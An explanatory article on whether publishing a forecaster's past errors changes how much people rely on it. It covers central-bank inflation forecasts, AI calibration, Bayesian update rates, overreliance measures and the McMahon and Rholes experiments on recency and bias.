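# Does Showing a Forecaster's Past Errors Change How Much People Rely on It?

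## What counts as showing past errors, and how reliance is measured

Forecast error is the difference between a forecast and what happened. Some institutions publish the size of their past errors next to their current forecasts so that readers can judge how much to rely on the new ones. Economists, weather researchers and psychologists have tested experimentally whether readers use this record. The same question now applies to AI systems, which make many confident claims of uneven accuracy.

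The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in July, for example, includes a table of past errors as well as current forecasts. The middle forecast among its officials for inflation in 2027 is 2.3%, and the typical miss for consumer-price forecasts made that far ahead is ±1.6 percentage points. Together the two numbers make a range from 0.7% to 3.9%. The Federal Reserve puts the chance of landing inside such a range at about 70%, provided that uncertainty now resembles the past and the risks are balanced. A reader who saw only the range of the officials' forecasts, from 1.9% to 2.8%, would expect a much narrower range of outcomes.

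The ±1.6, however, summarises summer forecasts for the years 2006 to 2025 by various private and government forecasters, including the Fed. It also refers to the consumer price index, while the officials forecast the personal consumption expenditures price index. Readers therefore learn how accurate forecasters in general have been on a similar measure, which is useful but isn't quite the officials' own track record.

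### Forms of display

A single average error like this one is the most compact form, but it doesn't show whether the errors grew or shrank over time. McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, showed American participants twelve quarters of an imaginary central bank's inflation forecasts alongside actual inflation. Three of their histories have the same average miss, 83 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). In one, the misses stay about the same size from year to year. In another, they shrink from an average of 171 basis points in the first year to 13 in the third, and in the last they grow from 13 to 171. Someone who saw only the average could not tell these three banks apart, but the difference is obvious on a chart of forecasts against outcomes.

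A chart can also show successive vintages of a forecast for one target, meaning the versions issued on different dates. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), issued that June, Fed officials' median forecast for inflation in 2026 was 2.4%. It rose to 2.7% by March 2026 and 3.6% by June 2026. The FRED Blog, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, charts vintages of the Fed's growth and interest-rate projections side by side. Such a chart shows revisions, and it shows errors only if it also includes the outcome.

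A forecast chart can also show past errors as an uncertainty band. The Fed shades a range around its median projection and bases the width on its errors from the previous 20 years. Another forecaster might base the width on a model's simulations or on personal judgement, and the band would look the same. A reader who skips the note under the Fed's chart therefore won't know that the range reflects past errors.

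For warnings and tests, where the event either happens or doesn't, a common summary is the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that the event didn't follow. It can be confused with medicine's false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy people whom a test flags. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 10 are ill, and the test flags 9 of the ill and 99 of the healthy. The false-positive rate is 99 out of 990, or 10%, while the false-alarm rate is 99 out of 108, or 92%. Both figures are accurate, but neither includes the one ill person whom the test missed.

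The last form is a table showing how often the source was right at each level of confidence it stated. It suits sources that attach a probability to each claim.

### Average error, bias and calibration

Two invented forecasters, A and B, each predict inflation for the same five years. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a negative error means the forecast was too low.

| Year | Outcome | A's forecast | A's error | B's forecast | B's error |
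|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. For both forecasters it is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.6 points. The Fed uses a related measure, the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. The root mean squared error here is 0.63 points for both forecasters.

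Bias is the average error with the plus and minus signs kept. It shows whether a forecaster tends to miss in one direction, which readers can't tell from a display of the average miss alone. A's errors add up to zero, so A has no bias. B's add up to −3.0, a bias of −0.6 points a year. Readers can't use A's record to correct its next forecast, because the misses go both ways. They can correct B's by adding 0.6, which would have cut B's average miss over these five years from 0.6 to 0.16. But five years is little evidence for such a correction, and B may have noticed the habit too.

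The same thing happens in real experiments. Among McMahon and Rholes's histories with an average miss of 83 basis points, the steady one has a bias of about +2, while the improving and worsening ones have biases of about −51 and −52. So the steady bank differs from the other two in bias as well as in the timing of its errors. Comparing the improving bank with the worsening one avoids that problem, and McMahon and Rholes report that their results are qualitatively the same after allowing for bias.

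Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such claims prove right. Here is an invented AI system that has made 200 claims, sorted by the confidence it attached to them:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The system is well calibrated at 60%, but overconfident by 10 points at 80% and by 15 points at 95%. The average gap, weighted by the number of claims, is 10 points. Overall, the system got 145 of 200 claims right, or 72.5%.

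A reader with this table can treat a new "95%" as about 80%, and can still see that it deserves more weight than a "60%". The overall accuracy of 72.5% doesn't help a reader do this, because it is the same for every claim. Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help. A system that gave 72.5% for each of these 200 claims would be perfectly calibrated, but a reader couldn't use its confidence to pick out the wrong ones.

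### Records that people read, records that people live through, and plain uncertainty

The displays above all show the reader a record, but people can also learn a source's record by using it and finding out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants talked through five reasoning questions with an AI assistant without being told how accurate it was. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, so by the fifth question they had seen how often the assistant had been right.

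The second experiment was identical except that participants received no ground-truth feedback, meaning they were never told the correct answers. The assistant made just as many errors, but participants had no reliable way to count them. People need this feedback to learn a forecaster's record from experience, but not when the record is described to them.

A described record can also cover hundreds of cases, including rare failures that a single user might not encounter for years. An experienced record is usually short, and the person has often lost something from each mistake. The two kinds of record can overlap. In McMahon and Rholes's study, participants watched the bank's past quarters appear on screen one second apart, which is a described record shown piece by piece, but they also learned the actual inflation rate after each round of making their own forecasts.

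A plain statement of uncertainty differs from a record of past errors. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowdworkers an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, each with a percentage for the system's certainty. The researchers computed that percentage from the probabilities inside the model. Participants weren't shown how often verdicts at that level of certainty had turned out right. Readers can't tell from such a percentage how much it has been checked against outcomes, if at all.

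The Federal Reserve separates its record of past errors from judgements about current uncertainty. Besides the table of past errors, it asks each official whether uncertainty about the present forecast is higher than, lower than or similar to the average of the past 20 years. Experiments on hedged wording or certainty scores are at best indirect evidence about the effect of showing error records, even though all three could be called "communicating uncertainty".

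### Trust and reliance

Trust is what people say or feel about a source, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. Reliance is how far people act on a source's claim or move their own estimate towards it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue that trust ratings can't replace a measure of whether people rely on the right advice.

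For numerical forecasts a common measure of reliance is the update rate. The participant gives an estimate, sees the forecast, and may then revise:

update rate = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (forecast − first estimate)

Suppose a reader expects inflation of 3.3%, sees the Fed's forecast of 2.3% and revises the estimate to 2.7%. The reader has closed 0.6 of a gap of 1.0, an update rate of 60%. A rate of 0% means the forecast had no effect, and 100% means the reader adopted it outright. The rate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and it becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the forecast, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. McMahon and Rholes, who use the update rate to measure a central bank's credibility, limit the most extreme 5% of values at each end.

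For claims that are either right or wrong, most experiments use the judge-advisor framework, in which a person, the judge, receives advice and decides what to do with it. In many versions, the judge answers once before the advice and once after. The first answer matters because a person who already agreed with the AI hasn't meaningfully relied on it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers then either count how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice, or check whether the person and AI together do better than the person alone.

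Following a wrong claim is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Both terms can also describe reliance on the source as a whole. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines users as over-reliant when they trust an AI that performs worse than they would, and under-reliant when they fail to use one that performs better. The two senses can conflict. For example, a doctor who is right 70% of the time might have an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the doctor can't tell which of the AI's diagnoses are wrong, following it every time is sensible, but a researcher who scores each claim separately will record overreliance in a fifth of the cases.

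Reliance percentages from different studies may not be comparable, because studies define reliance differently. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, list several definitions, including the accuracy of the final decision given right or wrong advice, and the ratio of following wrong advice to not following it. The percentages also depend on the options participants are given. In the fact-checking experiment of Warren and colleagues, the alternative to using the AI's verdict was to "do more research", a milder step than declaring the verdict false.

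Trust and reliance tend to go together, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's recommendations at r = 0.425, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (r² = 0.18). One participant's comment suggests part of the reason: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who distrusts the AI but checks its claim and finds it correct will still follow it.

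People may also rely on a source they distrust because it is convenient or because they have nothing better. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts highly but used them less, which the study attributes partly to social barriers. Interviews can't establish how common this pattern is, but they show how displaying errors might lower trust ratings without changing behaviour. Recording both trust and behaviour is safer, as in the snow-forecast experiment of *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, where participants rated their trust and also decided whether to close schools.

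### Three questions to ask of a displayed record

Does reliance change when people see past errors? If so, does it rise or fall? And do people get better at telling right claims from wrong ones? An experiment can answer the first two and leave the third wide open. Imagine 100 two-option questions on which an AI gives the right answer 80 times and the wrong answer 20 times. People see its answers with no record, or with one of two different displays of its record:

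| Display | Right claims followed (of 80) | Wrong claims followed (of 20) | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Display 1 | 48 | 12 | 56 |
| Display 2 | 72 | 6 | 86 |

Without a record, people follow 90% of right claims and 90% of wrong ones. Display 1 lowers both figures to 60%, so people rely less on the claims but are no better at telling right from wrong. A researcher who looked only at the wrong claims would find that overreliance had fallen by a third. But people now reject 32 right claims instead of 8, and they end up with 18 fewer correct answers. Display 2 lowers overall reliance only to 78%, and the whole drop comes from wrong claims.

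A bare average probably could not produce the Display 2 result by itself, because "This system is right 80% of the time" is the same message next to every claim. It might still help people who can tell when their own judgment is reliable, since they could defer to the system when unsure and keep their own answer when sure. A table of accuracy by confidence is more likely to produce the result, provided that the system's confidence differs between its right and wrong claims.

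Inflation forecasts are almost never exactly right, so nobody can sort them into two columns like these. The nearest equivalent is to ask whether people revise their estimates further towards the forecasts of those with small past errors than of those with large ones, and whether their final estimates are closer to the outcome. How much further people should revise depends on the precision of the forecaster's record and the quality of their own first estimate.

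## How much a past record should change reliance

A reader who knows the typical size of a forecaster's errors, and of their own, can calculate how far to move their own estimate towards the forecast. The calculation comes from Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. McMahon and Rholes use this calculation as the benchmark in their central-bank experiment.

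### The best update rate

Suppose that the reader's estimate and the forecast are both right on average, and that their errors are unrelated. Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors, so a typical error of 0.5 points means a variance of 0.25 and a precision of 4. ("Typical error" here is the root mean squared error.) Call the reader's precision a and the forecaster's precision b. If the reader closes a share w of the gap, then

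revised estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × forecast

The error of the revised estimate mixes the two errors in the same proportions. Because they are unrelated, its variance is

(1 − w)²/a + w²/b

This is smallest where w/b = (1 − w)/a, which gives

best update rate = b / (a + b)

Here is what the formula implies for a reader whose own typical error is 1 point, so that a = 1:

| Forecaster's typical error | Precision b | Best update rate | Reader's typical error afterwards |
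|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.83 |

In the bottom row, the forecaster is clearly worse than the reader but still deserves almost a third of the weight. Ignoring the forecast leaves the reader with a typical error of 1. Adopting it raises the error to 1.5, while moving 31% of the way toward it cuts the error to 0.83. So a poor record is usually a reason to rely on a forecast less, but rarely a reason to ignore it.

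How far readers should move from their own estimate toward a forecast also depends on their own accuracy. A reader who is just as accurate as the forecaster whose typical error is 0.5 should move halfway to that forecaster's estimate, and a reader whose typical error is 2 should move 94% of the way.

The assumption that errors are unrelated is strong, since readers and forecasters often follow the same news. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best rate for the good forecaster rises from 0.80 to 1, and the rate for the poor one falls from 0.31 to 0.14. When two sources share most of their information, combining them improves accuracy less, so picking the better one matters more.

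McMahon and Rholes use the average absolute miss in place of the variance in the formula. With the reader's figure still at 1, the update rates for forecasters at 0.5 and 1.5 become 0.67 and 0.40, so their benchmark responds less sharply to the record than the textbook version does. Their participants responded even less. The benchmark also describes one person, whereas an average update rate of 50% across a group could mean that everyone went halfway or that half of the people went all the way. *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations* (Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar, 2025) found that households respond more to precise-looking forecasts mainly because more of them revise at all.

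### Correcting for a known bias

If a forecaster's errors average γ, with error defined as forecast minus outcome, the reader should subtract γ from the forecast before applying the update rate. Forecaster B in the earlier table had a bias of −0.6, so a new forecast of 2.3% from B is corrected to 2.9%. A reader who expected 3.3% and has an update rate of 0.8 should then end up at about 3.0%, instead of 2.5% without the correction.

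A researcher could mistake the reader's revision for distrust, because it is an update rate of only 32% when measured against the published 2.3%. A reader who started at 2.5% should move up to 2.8%, away from the published forecast, and would get a negative update rate even though the revision is correct.

Correcting for bias also changes how precise the forecaster is, because

mean squared error = bias² + variance

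B's mean squared error of 0.40 consists of 0.36 from bias and 0.04 from random error. A had no bias, so all 0.40 is random error. Once the reader corrects for B's bias, B's typical error is 0.2, while A's is still 0.63. A reader whose own typical error is 1 should then move 96% of the way to B's corrected forecast but only 71% of the way to A's, although the two forecasters' average misses are identical. With five years of data, 96% is too high, but it is plausible that B's corrected forecast deserves more weight than A's.

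How far back a reader looks can change how much they correct a forecast. In McMahon and Rholes's experiment, the bank whose forecasts got worse had a bias of about −52 basis points over all twelve quarters, but −171 over the last four. Its average miss in those four quarters was also 171 basis points, so every forecast that year was too low. A reader using the full record might add half a percentage point to the bank's next forecast, while one using only the last year might add 1.7 points.

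### What twelve errors can establish

A short record gives an imprecise estimate of a forecaster's skill, even if that skill never changes. Suppose the forecaster's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the typical error in the record is 1 point. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the forecaster's true typical error, and the best update rates the intervals' limits imply for a reader whose own typical error is 1 point.

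| Past errors in the record | True typical error | Best update rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 74% to 11% |
| 12 | 0.72 to 1.65 | 66% to 27% |
| 20 | 0.77 to 1.44 | 63% to 32% |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 56% to 43% |

With only twelve past errors, the number in McMahon and Rholes's histories, a reader can't tell whether to move a quarter or two thirds of the way toward the forecast. Twelve errors are also a weak basis for comparing forecasters, because one forecaster's typical error has to be about 1.8 times the other's before the difference passes a conventional significance test. Bias is just as hard to estimate. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on a bias estimated from twelve of them is about ±0.6 points, so a measured bias of −0.5 could easily be chance.

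Real records are often less informative than this. If a forecaster publishes year-ahead forecasts every quarter, a single surprise will cause several errors in a row, so twelve such errors contain less information than twelve independent ones.

A reader who already has some idea of how accurate forecasters usually are should react cautiously to a short record, so some of the weak response seen in experiments may be reasonable. A weak response is harder to justify when the differences between records are large enough, as between McMahon and Rholes's best and worst steady banks, whose average misses were 13 and 171 basis points.

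### What readers believed beforehand

Before seeing a record, the reader has to guess how accurate the source is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that there is no single Bayesian benchmark when people don't know how a source generates its messages (its data-generating process, or DGP). Any update rate between 0 and 1 is reasonable given some belief about the source's accuracy. A disclosed record replaces that belief with a figure, so the effect of disclosure depends on what the reader believed before.

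Disclosing a forecaster's record should lower reliance only among people who had overestimated its accuracy, and raise it among those who had underestimated it. For example, if readers' own typical error is 1 point and the record shows that the forecaster's is the same, they should all move 50% of the way from their own estimate to the forecast after disclosure. Readers who had thought the forecaster's typical error was 0.5 points should come down from 80%, and those who had thought it was 2 points should go up from 20%. If the two groups are equally large, the average is 50% both before and after disclosure, so an experimenter who reported only the average would find no effect, even though every participant's reliance had changed by 30 percentage points.

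We can't predict whether showing a forecaster's past errors will raise or lower reliance without knowing how accurate people already think the forecaster is. In *Better than Perceived?*, Bulutay (2024) surveyed about 1,440 German households in September 2022, asking how far the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts had missed on average between 2001 and 2021. The average miss was less than one percentage point, and 77 of the 94 forecasts had come within that distance. Only 13.5% of respondents chose the right range. At least 21% thought the average miss was bigger than 2.3 points, which was the largest single miss in the period. With an audience like this, a central bank would probably protect its credibility better by disclosing its errors than by keeping quiet about them.

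People also hold beliefs about bias. In a second survey a year later, 62% of respondents guessed that the bank's forecast for 2023 was below the inflation rate they expected. Someone who thinks the bank always forecasts too low will adjust its figures upward, and learning the size of the average miss won't stop them, because it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

All this assumes that readers absorb and believe the record. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their 377 participants that an AI system, which judged from photographs whether people were over 21, was right about 76% of the time. At the end, the two groups' average estimates of its accuracy differed by only about one percentage point, and the groups had revised their judgments in much the same way. The formula predicts this result when disclosure does not change b.

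### Why one average can't pick out the wrong claims

When claims are either right or wrong, people must decide which ones to follow, rather than how far to move toward them, as with an inflation forecast. The invented AI from earlier gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its users follow 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If they learn its error rate and cut their reliance from 90% to 75% across the board, they will follow 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones. They avoid 3 errors but lose 12 correct answers. Any across-the-board cut loses four correct answers for every error avoided, because the AI gives four right answers for every wrong one.

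When the record is split by the AI's confidence, 57 of 60 high-confidence answers were right, compared with 23 of 40 low-confidence answers. People who follow 95% of the high-confidence answers and 45% of the low-confidence ones still follow 75 answers overall, but only 10.5 of those are wrong (2.85 + 7.65) and 64.5 are right (54.15 + 10.35).

Whether this leaves them better off depends on what they do with the answers they reject. Suppose that they work these out alone and get 70% right, whether or not the AI was right:

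| What people follow | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 90% of everything | 72 | 18 | 79 |
| 75% of everything | 60 | 15 | 77.5 |
| 95% of high-confidence, 45% of low-confidence | 64.5 | 10.5 | 82 |
| All high-confidence, no low-confidence | 57 | 3 | 85 |

People who know only the AI's average accuracy should follow all its answers, because it is right 80% of the time and they are right 70% of the time. Relying on it less would make them less accurate. People who also know its accuracy on high- and low-confidence answers separately can reach 85% by using their own judgment on the low-confidence ones, where they are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 57.5% of the time. If they were right only 50% of the time alone, this breakdown would not help them, because the AI would be more accurate in both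 groups. A more detailed record helps only if it reveals some cases where the reader has a better alternative.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a way of separating less reliance from better-placed reliance. "Reliance loss" is what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely. "Discrimination loss" is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. In the invented example, people who follow 75% of everything end up 7.5 answers short of the best possible 85. If they had still followed 75 answers but chosen them well (all 60 high-confidence ones and 15 others), they would have got 83.1 right. So 1.9 of the missing answers are reliance loss and 5.6 are discrimination loss. (Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, which this example ignores.)

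A reanalysis of an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, found that participants had followed the AI more often than they should have, but that this had hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a display that only made those participants more cautious could have improved their performance very little.

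Another of their reanalyses seems to suggest the opposite, but it is weak evidence that showing an AI's average accuracy helps people catch its mistakes. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, and those who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explaining its predictions. The accuracy figure may have helped people judge when to defer to the AI. However, the AI was so much better than the participants that the best policy was to follow it almost always.

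Even the best policy can look bad if a researcher grades each answer separately, as with the doctor in the earlier example. The people in the bottom row of the table follow 3 wrong answers and reject 23 right ones, which counts as 26 mistakes under the definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis use. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes grading each answer from grading the strategy, which treats relying on the AI as appropriate whenever it is expected to perform better than the person. The same people make no mistakes under this second standard. It is fairer to readers of a record, who can know how often a kind of claim fails but not which one will fail next.

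The split works only if confidence tracks accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear difference between models' confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones. If the invented AI were like that, about 48 of its 60 high-confidence answers and 32 of its 40 low-confidence answers would be right. A reader who followed 95% of the first group and 45% of the second would then accept 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones, the same as with the across-the-board cut. Confidence that is merely too high is easier to correct for. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. A reader could subtract nine points, but confidence on the hardest questions would still be too high, because overconfidence rose with difficulty.

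A record can be divided by verdict as well as by confidence. The age-guessing AI in Kovach and colleagues' study answered "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and "under 21" for 70% of those who were under. Half of the photographs showed people over 21, so an "under 21" verdict was right about 80% of the time (70 out of 87) and deserved more weight than an "over 21" verdict, which was right about 73% of the time (83 out of 113). Participants in the informed group couldn't work out how often each verdict was right, because they saw only the 83% and the 70% and nobody told them that the photographs were evenly divided.

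### When to discount old errors

The calculations so far weight all past errors equally, which is right as long as neither the forecaster nor the world has changed. If a central bank adopts a new model, a company replaces the AI system behind a product, or inflation becomes harder to predict, the older errors were made under conditions that no longer hold.

One way to allow for this is to let the weights shrink at a constant rate. In the version that McMahon and Rholes use, an error from j quarters before the latest one gets the weight

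λ(1 − λ)^j

With λ = 0.2, the latest error gets a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The improving and worsening banks both have an average miss of 83 basis points when all quarters count equally. With these weights, the average miss is about 43 basis points for the improving bank and 127 for the worsening one. This calculation scales the weights to add up to one and uses the year's average miss for each quarter.

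McMahon and Rholes weight all twelve quarters equally in their benchmark because the sample is so small, but equal weighting is debatable for these two banks. The average miss in the worst year is thirteen times that in the best year, and an unchanged forecaster with independent errors would produce such a gap well under once in a thousand times. However, the worsening bank's last four misses all went in the same direction, so they may reflect one lasting shock and be closer to one piece of bad luck than to four. McMahon and Rholes acknowledge that participants might see a structural change where none has occurred. Any discounting of older quarters should apply equally to both banks, so that old successes and old failures lose weight at the same rate.

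Discounting older errors also reduces the information in the record. With λ = 0.2, twelve errors are about as informative as eight equally weighted ones. With λ = 0.4, they are about as informative as four, and the true typical error could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

Statisticians face the same trade-off when they decide how much past data to use in a forecasting model. Using the full history is best only when there has been no break, according to *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026), because after a break it includes outdated observations. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), letting the data determine the window lost almost no accuracy when nothing had changed, and cut forecast errors by at least 28% when something had. The fixed windows in the financial-risk study ran from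 250 to 750 observations, though, and someone looking at twelve errors can't detect a break that way unless it is enormous. They need outside information, such as the date when the forecaster changed its model.

The Federal Reserve's table of past errors uses a blunter rule, giving each error full weight for 20 years and none after that. Its errors for 2008 will count as much as last year's until the window starts in 2009, when they will drop out. The figure that Bulutay gave German households stopped at 2021. They received it in September 2022, when the latest euro-area inflation reading was 9.1%. A household could accept that the figure was correct and still doubt that it applied to the next forecast.

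## Experiments that disclose a central bank's record

A real central bank has only one history, so nobody can observe how the public would have treated its forecasts if its past errors had been smaller or had come at a different time. McMahon and Rholes therefore invented banks whose records differed in these ways. All of their participants saw a record, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one makes people rely on a forecast more or less. Bulutay tested this with German households by telling only some of them how accurate the European Central Bank (ECB) had been, but all of those households received the same flattering figure.

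### Steady records, good and bad

McMahon and Rholes recruited Americans through the online platform Prolific, in several waves between February 2022 and March 2023. After passing a required quiz on the instructions, participants worked through three histories. For each, they saw the bank's twelve-quarter record and a short text stating the average miss for each year and for the whole period. They estimated inflation in the thirteenth quarter and gave a range they thought would almost certainly contain it. Then they saw the bank's own forecast and could revise both answers. A perfect estimate earned $1, and every percentage point of error halved the payment. The software paid for one randomly chosen set of answers, from before or after the revision, so participants had reason to take both seriously.

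In one wave, 528 participants ended with a bank whose misses had stayed about the same size for three years. That size varied between groups:

| Bank's average miss (basis points) | Update rate | Benchmark | Average earnings, first estimate | Average earnings, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 71% | 84% | $0.37 | $0.72 |
| 36 | 58% | 70% | $0.34 | $0.56 |
| 60 | 58% | 61% | $0.34 | $0.54 |
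| 83 | 60% | 54% | $0.32 | $0.48 |
| 171 | 47% | 41% | $0.32 | $0.38 |

The benchmark is the best update rate given the bank's average miss and the uncertainty that participants stated about their own estimates. People relied more on the most accurate bank, but their response was weak. Making the average miss thirteen times as large lowered the update rate by 24 percentage points, compared with 43 for the benchmark. The update rate hardly changed between average misses of 36 and 83 basis points, and its further drop to 47% isn't statistically significant. The departures from the benchmark are clearest for the two most accurate banks, which people gave about 12 points too little weight.

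McMahon and Rholes suggest that people do not account for their own uncertainty. In this wave, participants who gave wide ranges had a higher benchmark but moved no further towards the forecast than those who gave narrow ones. But in the wave that varied the timing of the misses, the more uncertain participants did move further.

The earnings give a rough idea of how much relying on the forecast helped. A first estimate that earned 37 cents was about 1.4 points off, and a revised one that earned 72 cents was about half a point off, so people who saw the best bank's forecast gained a lot by following it. Adopting it outright would have earned them about 91 cents, because McMahon and Rholes designed each new forecast to miss by roughly as much as the bank had missed in the past year. But everyone who saw the same history faced the same outcome, so each row reflects a single quarter of inflation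 and the exact amounts shouldn't be taken too seriously.

People can also end up closer to the outcome without being able to tell a bank's good forecasts from its bad ones. Neither study measures whether people reject the forecasts that turn out to be wrong, because participants in one saw only one new forecast from each bank and Bulutay's households saw only one ECB forecast.

### Early misses and late misses

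In another wave, 516 people saw, in one of six orders, the three banks described earlier, whose accuracy had improved, held steady or worsened. All three had the same average forecast error of 83 basis points.

| Bank | Average miss in the last year | Update rate | Update rate after correction for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 13 | 64% | 28% |
| Steady | 83 | 59% | almost unchanged |
| Worsening | 171 | 11% | 16% |

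Before the correction in the last column (discussed below), the difference in reliance between the improving and steady banks is small enough to be chance, while reliance on the worsening bank falls sharply. The same pattern appears in comparisons of each person's responses to different banks, so it doesn't come from differences between groups of people.

McMahon and Rholes call this recency bias, a tendency to judge the bank mainly by its latest forecasts. To measure it, they used a participant's update rate and stated uncertainty to calculate how inaccurate the participant must have thought the bank was. They then found the value of λ, the rate at which older errors lose weight, that would produce this impression from the twelve errors on the screen. This value was 0.245 for the improving bank, which puts 68% of the weight on the last four quarters. For the worsening bank it was 0.622,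 which puts 98% of the weight on the last four quarters and 62% on the latest quarter alone.

These weights depend on the assumption that people move less towards a forecast only because they think the bank's errors are larger. If people hold back for any other reason, the weights will overstate how much they focus on recent errors.

The term "bias" is also debatable. The new forecasts missed by about as much as those of the last year, so the last year was the better guide in this experiment. A participant who adopted the worsening bank's forecast would have earned about 31 cents, while first estimates in that history earned 68 cents on average. Participants could not have known this for certain in advance, but those who hardly moved towards the worsening bank's forecast were right not to adopt it.

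### Recency or a correction for bias?

The 11% could also have arisen because every forecast the worsening bank made in the last year was too low, and participants who corrected for this would seem to distrust the bank.

Suppose the bank forecasts 2.0% and a participant's first estimate is 3.2%. The participant adds last year's miss of 1.7 points to the forecast and adopts the corrected figure of 3.7%. The measured update rate is −42%. A second participant with the same first estimate moves halfway to the published forecast, an update rate of 50%. The average of the two rates is 4%, which looks as though people ignored the bank, although both participants used its forecast.

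Over all twelve quarters, the improving and the worsening bank both forecast about half a point too low on average. In an appendix, McMahon and Rholes recalculate the update rates as if everyone had corrected for this bias. The gap between the two banks' rates shrinks from 53 percentage points to 13 but remains statistically significant. The estimated λ is about twice as high for the worsening bank (0.56 against 0.275). So the timing of the errors still seems to matter after the correction, though its effect may be much smaller than in the headline figures.

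The half-point correction doesn't suit either bank very well. The improving bank had missed by only 13 basis points in the final year of its history, so it's hard to see why anyone would still add half a point to its forecast. Participants' first estimates in that history were already good, earning 82 cents on average, which corresponds to a miss of about 0.3 points. The gap between a participant's estimate and the bank's forecast was therefore often smaller than the correction, which would reverse the direction many people were supposed to move. That makes the 28% hard to interpret. For the worsening bank, half a point is too little if people were correcting for the final year's misses. McMahon and Rholes don't report a version that uses the final year's bias, and it could change the 16% considerably.

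The steadily worst bank is a more informative comparison because it also missed by 171 basis points on average in its last year, but its misses went in both directions and almost cancelled out. People closed 47% of the gap to its forecast, compared with 11% for the worsening bank. If people had judged the worsening bank only by the size of its recent misses, they should have relied on it about as much as on the steadily worst one. The size of the recent misses can therefore explain a fall from 59% to about 47%. Some other feature of the worsening bank must explain the remaining 36 points, such as its misses all going the same way or its visible decline after two better years. After the correction for bias, average reliance on the two banks no longer differs significantly, which suggests that the direction of the misses matters a good deal. The two groups took part in different waves, so the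 comparison isn't as clean as one within a single wave.

Two further checks only partly answer the objection. McMahon and Rholes repeated the timing experiment with 518 people and reversed the errors, so that forecasts had been too high instead of too low. The pattern was similar, so people were probably not just punishing the bank for failing to warn them of high inflation. But the worsening bank with reversed errors is just as biased as the original, so the objection stands. In the second check, 504 people forecast average inflation over the next three years, and the pattern appeared again. This is harder to explain if participants simply expected the latest misses to continue for another quarter or so, since such misses should matter less over three years. A more direct test would use a worsening bank whose last four misses alternated between too high and too low.

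McMahon and Rholes also conclude that a bank loses credibility faster than it regains it. Their uncorrected figures don't show this very clearly. After one accurate year, people closed 64% of the gap to the improving bank's forecast, not far below the 71% for a bank that had been accurate all along. The conclusion rests mainly on a comparison with the benchmark. The worsening bank's update rate differs from the benchmark about five times as much as the improving bank's does. But reliance on the improving bank had little room to rise, since even the best record produced only 71%. With the correction for bias, the recovery looks much less complete (28% against 77%), but those figures depend on the doubtful half-point adjustment.

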